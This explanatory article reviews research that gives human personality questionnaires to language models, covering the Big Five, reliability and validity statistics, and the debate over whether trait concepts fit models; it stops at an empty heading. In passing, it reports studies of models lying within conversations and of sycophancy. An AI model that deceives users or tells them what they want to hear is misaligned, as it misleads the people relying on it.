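# Personality research on language models: whether it is a psychology question, and how psychologists can take part

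## What personality means in psychology and how it came to be tested in language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text. Since 2022 researchers have given these models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, instructed them to play characters, and described the results in words like "extraverted" and "neurotic". The models' answers to the questionnaires can be scored, but researchers disagree about whether the scores mean the same thing for a model as for a person, and about who is equipped to find out. Both disagreements depend on ideas from personality psychology and on how developers build language models.

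### Traits and the Big Five

Psychologists use the word personality for the fairly stable patterns in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, especially those that set one person apart from another. They usually describe it in terms of traits, which are lasting dispositions that differ between individuals and help explain what they do across situations. A trait such as shyness differs from a state such as nervousness before an exam, which passes when the exam ends. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on models, also distinguishes traits from states.

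A trait is also a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly. A psychologist infers conscientiousness from kept appointments, finished work or answers to questions. According to Ye and colleagues, psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, typically treats the trait as the cause of the answers. On this view, a woman agrees that she finishes what she starts because she is conscientious. This causal claim is stronger than a summary of her behaviour, and it is the hardest part of the concept to apply to a machine.

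Psychologists drew the standard list of human traits from dictionaries. In 1884 the British scientist Francis Galton considered sampling the language for words about character, and the assumption behind his idea is now called the lexical hypothesis. *The Essential-Trait Approach*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, explains the hypothesis as the idea that people invent words for whatever matters to them, such as "rain", so the words they have for one another should cover the differences between people that matter.

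Researchers therefore collect trait words and cut the list to a workable length. They then ask people to rate themselves, or others they know well, on every word. For each pair of words, they calculate a correlation, which measures how closely the two ratings rise and fall together across all the people rated. People rated high on "talkative" tend to be rated high on "outgoing" and "energetic" too, but may be rated high or low on "organized". Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the whole table of correlations.

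Raymond Cattell reduced thousands of English descriptors to sixteen factors in this way. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, who worked with ratings that US Air Force officers gave their peers, needed only five. Many writers date the five-factor model from Warren Norman's paper of 1963, according to McCrae and John (1992). Psychologists who started from existing questionnaires, some of them meant for psychiatric diagnosis or for hiring, arrived at much the same five. They are now called the Big Five:

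- openness (curious, imaginative)
- conscientiousness (organized, reliable)
- extraversion (talkative, assertive)
- agreeableness (kind, forgiving)
- neuroticism (anxious, touchy)

The list of five factors is not settled. McCrae and John concede that the factors' names are partly a historical accident, and *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) opens with Stephen Jay Gould's remark that the world does not arrive in neat packages. A rival model, HEXACO, has six dimensions, including honesty-humility. More important for what follows, the factors come from comparing many people, so they describe how people differ from one another. Factor analysis alone does not show what inside a person produces those differences.

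The Big Five came from studies of trait words, so the pattern psychologists found is partly a pattern in text, which is what language models learn from. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text* reports that SurveyBot3000, a model trained for the purpose, could predict from wording alone how answers to survey questions correlate. A model's answers could therefore correlate as people's answers do because the model has learned which statements go together. The same correlations would be better evidence of a trait in a person.

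### From answers to a score, and what makes a score good

Most personality research relies on inventories, which are questionnaires that produce trait scores. The Big Five Inventory, one of the most common, has 44 short statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score for a trait is the average rating of its statements (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Humanizing LLMs*). Because the scores reflect what respondents say about themselves, psychologists have to argue separately that they are accurate.

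Some items on a personality scale are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with "I worry a lot" raises the score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Psychologists flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before averaging, so on a five-point scale an answer *x* becomes 6 − *x*. Someone who gives 4 to both statements scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the midpoint. Psychologists include these items to expose response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction whatever the item says. On a scale with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, someone who agrees with everything out of politeness will contradict himself, and his score will move towards the midpoint.

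An extraversion score of 3.4 is high or low only in comparison with other people's scores, so the choice of comparison group matters. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared models' scores for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy with those of 470 American psychology undergraduates.

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent scores, across its items or across repetitions. If a woman scores as a strong extravert on Monday and a strong introvert on Thursday, and nothing has happened to her in between, the test is unreliable.

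A consistent test can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Suppose the applicants who most want a job repeatedly get the highest scores on an employer's honesty questionnaire. The scores are reliable, but they reflect eagerness to please. Some evidence for construct validity comes from outside the questionnaire, such as whether people who score high on conscientiousness later do better at work.

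Content validity is the extent to which a test's items are relevant to the attribute and cover all of it. Experts usually judge this by reading the items. An extraversion inventory that asked only about parties would miss other signs of extraversion, such as taking charge of a committee.

Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way in both populations. In a country where junior staff are expected to keep silent, low ratings on the item "I speak up in meetings" may reflect good manners, which a researcher could mistake for introversion. Dong and colleagues mention a widely used mood questionnaire with items that people understand differently depending on language and culture. For language models, Ye and colleagues raise a more basic concern, which they call construct equivalence. They ask whether "personality" means the same thing when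 the respondent is a model. Any claim that a model is more agreeable than the average human assumes that it does.

### Where a model's manner comes from

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The result is called a base model. It has no settled manner of its own, and can continue an angry letter in an angry tone or a sermon in a pious one.

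Post-training gives a language model a personality. In a common version, people judge the model's answers, developers use those judgements to fit a reward function that scores each answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judges prefer patient and friendly replies, the model will produce more of them. *The Mind in the Machine* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a survey by computer scientists and psychologists, compares this with operant conditioning, in which a behaviour is strengthened by its consequences. Test results broadly fit this account. Ye and colleagues find that more advanced models usually score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, while GPT-3, an early model, scored above human averages on scales for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

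"The model's personality" can therefore refer to three different things. The first is a property of the trained network, the fixed set of numbers that produces every character the model plays. The second is the assistant persona, the helpful and polite character that post-training makes the model play by default. The third is a character set by a prompt, the text that a user or company supplies as input. A prompt such as "You are a shy librarian who dislikes surprises" makes the model play a librarian while the instruction is in effect, but it does not change the numbers in the network.

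A questionnaire score describes whichever produced the answers: the network, the assistant persona or a prompted character. If a librarian character scores low on extraversion, we can't infer anything about the assistant persona, and a network with a cheerful assistant persona may still be able to write despair. Ye and colleagues report that the same model may display different traits when the topic or the instructions change, and they treat this as a challenge to the assumption that traits are stable. This is a serious challenge for anyone who attributes a trait to the network, but it isn't a problem for descriptions of a prompted character, which is meant to change with the instructions.

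### The first studies

Researchers gave machines psychological tests long before language models existed. According to Ye and colleagues, a 1964 program could solve parts of intelligence tests, and by the early 2000s a field called "psychometric AI" aimed to build systems that would excel on every established test of mental ability. These tests had right answers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could respond to almost any written question, including ones that have no right answer for a machine, such as "How old are you?"

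In 2022, researchers first tested how language models reason, then turned to their personality. In June, Binz and Schulz (2022), then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, treated GPT-3 as a participant in classic experiments in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. One task was the "Linda problem", which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but GPT-3 chose it, as most people do. It answered six of twelve such vignettes correctly, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given.

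Binz and Schulz did not conclude that GPT-3 thinks like a person. The vignettes are famous, and the model's training text probably included them or close relatives. Small changes to a problem also led it to make mistakes. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, GPT-3 picked the right pair, but it picked a wrong one when the experimenters listed the same cards in a different order. Familiar test material and sensitivity to wording are also problems for published personality questionnaires.

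Personality tests followed the same year. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO inventory and a 21-item values scale, one item at a time, and also asked its age and gender. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and collected a hundred answers to each question at every temperature above zero. GPT-3 gave an average age of 27.5 and called itself female two thirds of the time. At higher temperatures, it gave younger ages and called itself male more often.

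Miotto and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 scores similarly to human samples in personality. Its average scores on the six traits, between 3.05 and 3.75, are close to the human ones. But the averages of the four human groups in their comparison all fall between 2.87 and 3.98, so any respondent who stayed a little above the midpoint would have looked human. The more important difference is in how much the scores varied, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.7 within each human group and 0.13 to 0.17 for GPT-3. A hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people, and the correlations between GPT-3's traits matched the human ones only partly. It is also hard to say whose personality was measured, since the prompt set no character and the self-reported ages ran from 13 to 75.

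Also in 2022, Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced the Machine Personality Inventory in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, and they later tried it on newer models. Its items come from existing human Big Five inventories and take the form "You feel comfortable around people", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The team, from artificial intelligence institutes and universities in Beijing, reasoned that an average score is not enough to establish a personality, and that a model should also answer all the items for one trait about as consistently as a human respondent does.

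Jiang and colleagues' results show how reverse-keyed items can affect personality scores. BART, a base model, scored 4.00 on extraversion and 3.83 on neuroticism, but the spread of its item scores suggests that it may have chosen the same extreme option throughout. With 24 items per trait, a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 1.73 is exactly what eighteen fives and six ones produce, and all five of BART's results fit this explanation. Its profile would then reflect how many items on each scale were reverse-keyed. The researchers recognized this risk and did not attribute a stable personality to BART.

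The team did credit two post-trained models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, with human-level consistency on all five traits. The figures support this for Alpaca, whose scatter was between 0.87 and 1.08 against a human average of about 1, but not for GPT-3.5, whose scatter ran from 1.22 to 1.76. On openness, extraversion and neuroticism, GPT-3.5's scatter was larger than that of GPT-NeoX, a base model that the team counted among those without a stable personality.

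Other early researchers let the models write freely. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) describes one such project, in which a separate classifier program assigned traits to the output of GPT-2, GPT-3 and two other models. The project's hypothesis was that a model takes on the personality of its training text. Caron and Srivastava, in *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave the model a description of a personality, or a person's answers to diagnostic questions, and examined how its apparent traits changed. They called the traits "perceived", which was more careful than the wording most other researchers used at the time.

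The field got a name in March 2023, when Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart posted *Machine Psychology* (2023), which proposed using the methods of psychological experiments to study how language models behave. He later rewrote the paper with co-authors from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Technical University of Munich, according to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from IRIS3D, the Stuttgart institution where he leads a research group. Also in 2023, Serapio-García and colleagues released a much larger psychometric study, and Huang and colleagues released a benchmark in which they gave five models thirteen scales from clinical psychology.

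Most of this work appeared where computer scientists publish. Miotto and colleagues presented theirs at a workshop on language processing and computational social science in Abu Dhabi, and Caron and Srivastava published in the proceedings of a language-processing conference. Of the nine people behind the thirteen-scale benchmark, one listed an institute of psychology as an affiliation. Psychology journals began publishing such work later. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, from institutions including the University of Mannheim and GESIS, a German social science institute, published *AI Psychometrics* in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* in 2024. They proposed using human inventories as diagnostic tools for models, and wrote that models acquire psychological traits "metaphorically speaking".

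These studies left two questions open. The first is whether human personality concepts apply to language models. If they do, psychologists already have most of the instruments, and the remaining work is to use them properly. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, take psychology's long-standing rules for sound testing as their example. If human concepts do not apply, researchers will have to work out other categories from the way models behave. The second question is whose expertise the research needs, and answering the first does not settle it. Even if the traits exist only in models, researchers will need someone who can build a reliable test for them. They will also need someone who can tell whether the answers came from the network, the assistant persona or a prompted character, even if the test is a flawless human inventory.

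## The view that human personality tests can be applied to models

Researchers can give human personality tests to language models without believing that a model has a mind. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert and colleagues argue that training text contains "sediments" of its writers' personalities, values and biases, which a model learns and which can then affect what it writes. Questionnaires consist of language, so a model can answer them, and psychologists have spent decades finding out which questions work. A company that wants to know whether a model is fit to screen job applications could use these tested questions instead of inventing its own.

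Pellert and colleagues gave human personality tests to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They paired each questionnaire item with each possible answer and recorded how likely the model rated each pairing. Six English-language models scored high on extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. On a questionnaire about moral beliefs, models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

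The most convincing comparison used a values questionnaire with two versions, identical except for "he" and "she". The model DeBERTa scored noticeably higher on achievement in the "he" version, which is evidence of gender bias whether or not DeBERTa has values. The personality scores need more support, because they are informative only if the personality questionnaire measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

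### How one model becomes 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tried to provide that support in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. The team, led from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge, complained that earlier researchers had reported models' scores without properly checking the tests. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

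Psychologists check a test by comparing many different respondents, but a model that answers a test once provides only one score per trait. The researchers therefore used prompts to simulate many respondents. In each prompt, they told the model to answer in keeping with a short biography, such as "I am a vegan. I love country music," and then gave an introductory phrase, a test item and the answer scale. They combined 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents. They used the same 1,250 for every test, so they could match each respondent's score on one test with its score on another.

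Each simulated respondent answered 419 items, which makes 523,750 answers per model. The main inventory was the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with 60 items for each of the Big Five traits. The second was the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The remaining items came from eleven scales for related attributes, including mood, aggression, values and creativity. The team gave the model one item at a time, without its earlier answers, and recorded the option to which it assigned the highest probability instead of having it write a reply.

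The 18 models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models and twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning that developers had trained them further to follow instructions. The newest was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

The sample of 1,250 consists of 50 characters, each questioned in 25 slightly different ways, so it is less varied than it looks. A statistical test that treats these as 1,250 independent people will overstate the precision of its results. The researchers acknowledge that this variation is not random enough for a proper factor analysis. Some biographies also nearly state a trait. One includes "I'm usually very shy", and another includes "People notice how organized I am".

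### Checking the scores

The team first tested reliability, using three statistics and requiring at least 0.70 on each. The best known is Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether the items on a scale rise and fall together across respondents. For a scale of *k* items, the formula is:

α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how spread out scores are. Suppose a scale has two items, each with a variance of 1. If the answers always rise and fall together, the total score has a variance of 4, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when the answers tend to move in opposite directions.

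The base model PaLM 62B had an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness and −0.35 for openness. One possible cause of the negative values is response bias, which the reverse-keyed items would expose. McDonald's omega, another of the three statistics, was 1.00 for the same answers, so reporting omega alone would have made the test look excellent.

The researchers then examined three parts of construct validity. For convergent validity, they correlated each trait's score on the IPIP-NEO with the same trait's score on the Big Five Inventory, and looked for a correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity is whether a test distinguishes different traits. Extraversion on one inventory should correlate more strongly with extraversion on the other than with agreeableness or neuroticism, and they required an average difference of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. For criterion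 validity, they checked whether the scores were related to other attributes as they are in people. For instance, agreeable characters should score low on aggression.

The table gives results from Serapio-García and colleagues for seven of the models.

| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Average convergent correlation | Average discriminant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
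| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. All six base models had convergent correlations near zero, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the instruction-tuned version of that model reached about 0.8. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones did better, and the small Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of only 0.28.

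The discriminant results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On the reported averages, only five of the twelve instruction-tuned models reach the required gap of 0.40, and Mixtral Instruct only just does. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the convergent correlation is 0.84 and the gap is 0.28, so the correlations between *different* traits have an average strength of 0.56. In people, the Big Five are only weakly related. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores may partly reflect whether each character was pleasant or unpleasant, which would raise or lower several scores together.

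An exploratory factor analysis also gave mixed results. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items grouped with the trait they were written to measure. For Mixtral Instruct, which had a convergent correlation of 0.80, fewer than 45% did.

Criterion validity was good for most of the larger instruction-tuned models. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. For Flan-PaLM 540B, these correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. But the criteria were also measured by questionnaire, and SurveyBot3000 could predict such correlations from wording alone.

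### Setting trait levels with adjectives

The researchers also tried to change the scores. They took 70 pairs of opposite adjectives that mark the Big Five in studies of people, such as "silent" and "talkative", and expanded the set to 104 adjectives. Adding qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave them nine levels for each trait. They put these descriptions into the prompts and gave the models the IPIP-NEO again.

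When the prompt targeted one trait, scores closely followed the requested level in eleven of the twelve models tested, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. The size of the change varied much more. The average difference in scores between the lowest and highest settings was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, out of a possible 4.00 on a five-point scale.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 540B's and GPT-4o's scores on each trait still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average, but Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52 between the "extremely low" and "extremely high" settings.

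The team also had four of the models write social media posts under the same prompts, and a text-analysis program rated the personality in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favours the models, because they were prompted with the same adjectives for both the questionnaire and the posts, while the people received no such instructions. Still, the experiment shows that an assigned personality affects more than test answers. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models' performance on capability and safety tests.

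### Studying behaviour without claims about inner life

The co-authored version of Hagendorff's *Machine Psychology* makes a broader case for psychological methods. It focuses on the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs. Users encounter a model's behaviour, which is often too complex to predict from the numbers inside the network. Outside researchers can also study the behaviour of commercial models whose developers keep those numbers secret.

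On this approach, a researcher works out in advance what a model would do if it had a certain attribute and what it would do otherwise, then uses good controls to rule out other explanations. For example, to test whether a model gives in to pressure, a psychologist could have users object to both its wrong answers and its correct ones. A model that backs down from wrong answers could simply be correcting its mistakes, but if it also abandons correct answers, it is probably yielding to pressure.

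Hagendorff and his co-authors also defend psychological vocabulary, arguing that a term can help explain behaviour even if nobody can match it to a particular part of the network. Psychologists already call people shy without being able to identify the neurons responsible. This is a good reason to call a model "agreeable" if the word helps predict what the model will do, but it doesn't show that a human questionnaire is the right way to measure agreeableness in a model.

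The same paper calls self-report, which questionnaires rely on, unreliable in both people and models. It also says that personality scores depend heavily on the prompt. A score should therefore count as a property of a model under a particular system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), not as a general property of the model.

The paper also recommends using many variations of each prompt and rewording published test items, since the originals may be in a model's training data. Serapio-García and colleagues varied their prompts but kept the original items, because rewording an item weakens its connection to the human research that supports it. Anyone who uses a published inventory on a model has to choose between items the model may have been trained on and items with weaker research support.

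### The argument from simulation

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, defend human tests on different grounds. They want to use models as stand-ins for people in social science experiments, and they set aside any personality the models themselves might have. They hold that a model has no mind of its own and that its developers do not intend it to have a new, non-human personality. Because it only simulates human personality, they conclude, assessment methods "should all the more strictly adhere to those applied to humans".

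The argument for applying human personality tests to models is sound when the models are used to simulate people. If a thousand simulated voters are to replace a thousand real ones, they should answer a personality inventory as real voters would. Researchers could not check this with a test designed around the peculiarities of language models.

Bai and colleagues propose testing a simulated population by whether its average Big Five scores change with age as human scores do, since the human pattern is similar across countries. They generate characters from census statistics, have a model add life stories, give each character a Big Five test and compare the resulting age curves with human data. They report that more detailed and realistic descriptions bring the simulated population closer to the real one. They prefer this test to construct validity and to confirmatory factor analysis, which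 checks whether answers fit a structure specified in advance. They point out that even human groups from different countries often fail such checks, and they argue that the field needs a method that can show gradual progress.

Matching the age curves is a useful test, but researchers who hold simulations to human standards still have good reason to keep the checks that Serapio-García and colleagues used. A model could make older characters more conscientious because its training text describes older people that way, even if each character's answers didn't fit together as a person's would.

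### Simulated people, characters and the default assistant

Simulated survey respondents are the clearest case for giving human tests to models, because researchers can compare them with real respondents. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) describes using interviews based on psychological principles to give the model information about a person. The researchers checked the simulated answers for reliability, trait structure and relation to outside outcomes. They report that the interviews made the differences among simulated people more like those among real people, and helped predict behaviour related to personality.

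Characters with assigned traits are also a good case, because the researcher knows the intended result. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) set each of the Big Five at a value from 0 to 100 and trained a small network to make a language model talk accordingly. They used two inventories in part of the training and kept two others for the final check. Scores on the latter two correlated with the targets at 0.97 to 0.99, with a typical error of about 9 to 12 points.

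People who read conversations between two such characters picked the one with the higher target 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The targets were random, so some pairs must have been hard to tell apart. Even so, near-perfect questionnaire results, which the training had rewarded, did not mean that readers could reliably see the difference.

The default assistant is not based on a real person and usually has no target score. Bai and colleagues exclude the model's own personality from their argument, so it does not support a claim that an assistant is conscientious. The validity results from Serapio-García and colleagues do not support that claim either, because each simulated respondent had a biography and the correlations show how well a network keeps its characters distinct and consistent.

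Some researchers apply human personality tests to the default assistant. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* uses human inventories to look for baseline traits in models that might support mental health care. This is reasonable because a patient will usually talk to the assistant, not to a character with a biography.

A defender of the tests could reply that the assistant is also a simulated human character, chosen by developers through post-training. That may be partly true, but to support it, a psychologist would have to establish measurement invariance between the assistant and people, and test many different assistants to check whether the inventory picks up real differences between them. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) investigate this second question in *Personality Without Persons?* and treat the use of these inventories on models as an open question.

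### What supporters of the view concede

The main advocates qualify their claims. Serapio-García and colleagues call models' personality "synthetic", and Pellert and colleagues describe models as "mere prediction machines". *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* attributes at most "personality expression" to models, meaning statistical regularities in their output, and says that recent tests measure behavioural tendencies rather than genuine dispositions. This is a large concession, because it gives up the usual claim that a trait causes the behaviour.

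Serapio-García and colleagues also list practical limits. They tested the models only in English, and most of the training text came from Western Europe and North America. The models received each item separately, whereas people fill in a whole questionnaire and remember their earlier answers. Choosing the most probable option may not reflect how a model writes, and the social media task involved no conversation. In the preprint's conclusion, the team still says it "conclusively" showed reliability and construct validity for larger instruction-tuned models. In the abstracts of both versions, they limit the claim to "some" models under "specific prompting configurations".

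Serapio-García was even more cautious when the journal version appeared. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, he called the idea that models have a personality "a loaded question" and warned against "blindly trusting survey instruments" written for people. He said a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively under the same prompts. He and his colleagues also suggest that researchers develop personality tests specifically for language models.

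## The view that models need different concepts

Some researchers accept that a model can answer a personality inventory but doubt that its answers reveal a personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, start from the definition of a trait. They collected six characteristics that many psychologists include in it. A personality trait

- lies inside the individual
- is fairly stable over time
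- is consistent across situations
- differs between individuals
- influences and predicts behaviour
- serves as a good summary of behaviour

The team then reviewed published Big Five research on models and concluded that models do not fully meet any of the six. Their paper is a short position statement for a workshop and contains no new experiments, so the conclusion depends on other people's results, which the team often calls mixed.

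### The six criteria applied to models

Human traits are internal because they come from how a person thinks and feels. Zierahn and colleagues doubt that models have anything similar, since a network that predicts the next token may only reproduce patterns in its training text. They describe the evidence as mixed. In some studies models answered the items of a scale consistently, and in others their answers changed with the test format. Neither result settles whether models have internal traits, because consistent answers can come from the wording of the items alone, as the results with SurveyBot3000 suggest, and inconsistent answers can come from an unsuitable test. It also matters little that a model's tendencies come from text, since people acquire many of theirs from their surroundings.

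The team also finds too little evidence to say whether models' scores are stable over time. Some researchers got similar scores when they repeated a test but did not report how strongly the two sets correlated, and others found limited stability. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites tests in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores held steady for about four months, across two versions. Stability over time is an awkward criterion for models. A model's weights stay the same until developers release a new version, so stability within one version is almost guaranteed, apart from randomness in word choice. Stability between versions would be more informative, but a new version may count as a different individual.

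The strongest argument against attributing traits to models is that they are inconsistent across situations. Their questionnaire scores change with the wording of the prompt, the character it assigns and the conversation partner. Differences between prompted characters are expected. Drift during a conversation is a bigger problem for anyone who attributes a trait to the assistant persona, because a trait should last longer than one conversation. Lin describes scores that also depend on whether the answer options are labelled with letters or numbers, which mainly discredits the test.

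Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and if questionnaires don't measure traits in models, their scores can't show that models lack consistent traits. Researchers can avoid this problem by observing behaviour. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed 27,803 records of 80 models working as agents, that is, using tools to carry out tasks such as software engineering step by step. Another language model labelled the actions in each step, and a text-analysis program counted types of words. This produced 318 features, such as how often a model returns to planning after evaluating its work.

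The researchers adjusted the features for the task and for the software that ran the agent, then applied three tests. They split each model's runs on a task into random halves and required a correlation of at least 0.70 between the halves, after a correction for their smaller size. They also required the differences between models on one task to correlate with those on other tasks, at an average of at least 0.30. Finally, they calculated how much of a feature's remaining variation lay between models:

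ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance within models)

They required a value of at least 0.10. Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. Factor analysis condensed the 79 into six dimensions, which the team named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

Some habits therefore recur across tasks and distinguish one model from another. But the thresholds were modest, so a feature could pass even if 90% of its remaining variation was between runs of the same model. The researchers also selected features for consistency, so the six dimensions provide little information about the 239 features that failed. And many of the 80 models are closely related, such as successive versions from one developer, so they are a less varied sample than 80 unrelated people.

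Zhao and colleagues' results also weaken the argument that models do not differ enough from one another. Zierahn and colleagues point out that most models give the same socially desirable answers, which they regard as strong support for a universal pattern, but models can share an average tendency and still differ from one another. In the agent records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the models that stated their plans most regularly, and GPT-5.1 and o3 were among those that did so least. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, also found differences between models with both a Big Five questionnaire and one designed for models, although the two questionnaires measured largely different things.

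The team again calls the evidence mixed on whether scores predict behaviour. Most of the favourable studies used a prompt to give a model a personality, then found effects on its essays, posts or risk-taking. The unfavourable ones compared models' self-reports with measures such as honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Because the favourable results come mostly from prompted characters, they don't show that the default assistant's score predicts anything. People's scores don't predict their behaviour perfectly either. Zhao and colleagues put the usual human correlation between self-reported traits and matching behaviour at about 0.30.

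Zierahn and colleagues are most confident about description. They call it highly implausible that traits made for people are as meaningful for models. They mention questionnaire items such as "I leave my belongings around", which make no sense for a program. This is a good objection to such items, but the word "careless" could still describe an agent that deletes the wrong file. Their better evidence is research in which personality tests failed measurement invariance between models and people. That undermines comparisons between human and model scores, but it doesn't rule out using some human trait words for models.

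### Whether there is anything to measure

Zierahn and colleagues allow that models may have stable traits of their own. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, raises a more basic problem, using a definition of validity that Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed in 2004. They define a test as valid only if the attribute exists in the person or thing being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because the air has a temperature and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand.

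A researcher who tests a model can't take either condition for granted. Suppose the model agrees with "I worry about the future". Human anxiety involves an experience of time, a self that persists and a body that can come to harm. Lin notes that nobody has established these features in current models. The model might agree because people often write such sentences. A high anxiety score would then reflect the training text, even if the score was reliable and the items correlated well.

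There is also evidence that something other than the attribute being measured can change models' answers. Lin describes research in which models judged moral dilemmas. When the experimenters kept the dilemmas the same but relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' preferences reversed.

Under Lin's argument, anyone who attributes anxiety to a model has to prove it, and good questionnaire statistics are not enough. The argument doesn't show that models have no traits. It is also more convincing for anxiety, which is partly a feeling, than for conscientiousness, which consists largely of habits such as checking one's work. Borsboom's conditions are hard for human tests to meet too, because factor analysis doesn't reveal what causes the differences between people.

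### Defining a trait by what it does

One reply comes from functionalism, the philosophical view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, not by the material they are made of. Anything that keeps time in the right way is a clock, whether it runs on springs or quartz. By the same reasoning, a model is conscientious if something in the network leads it to check its work, finish long tasks and resist shortcuts in the situations where a conscientious person would, even if it feels no pride in the finished job.

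This reply satisfies Borsboom's conditions only if an internal state produces both the behaviour and the test scores. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) make a weaker, behaviourist claim in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They treat a trait such as truthfulness as a quality that may appear as a consistent pattern in what a model does. This avoids claims about inner life, but a trait defined this way can't explain the behaviour, because calling a model "truthful" only means that it tells the truth.

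The behaviourist definition is still useful for describing how stable a pattern of behaviour is. Ward and colleagues call a trait stationary if it stays consistent through a conversation, and reflective if it mirrors how the model behaved earlier in that conversation. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context. A user who sees a model lie once would want to know which kind it is, because a model whose truthfulness is reflective may lie again later in the conversation.

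Lin comes close to functionalism by proposing "computational analogs", concepts that keep a trait's role in psychological theory without assuming a human mechanism. For anxiety, Lin suggests a combination of uncertain wording, negative language and hesitation, and for conscientiousness, systematic structure and consistent formatting. The second definition leaves out too much, because a model could produce tidy headings and still skip half the task. A functional definition has to describe the trait's role in enough detail to rule out models that don't fill it.

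Even a good functional account of one trait would not show that the Big Five are the right set of traits for models. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which studies how traits, situations and behaviour are related in models, relies on the Big Five and does not investigate alternatives. It also acknowledges that its findings may not extend to other systems.

### Describing tasks without trait words

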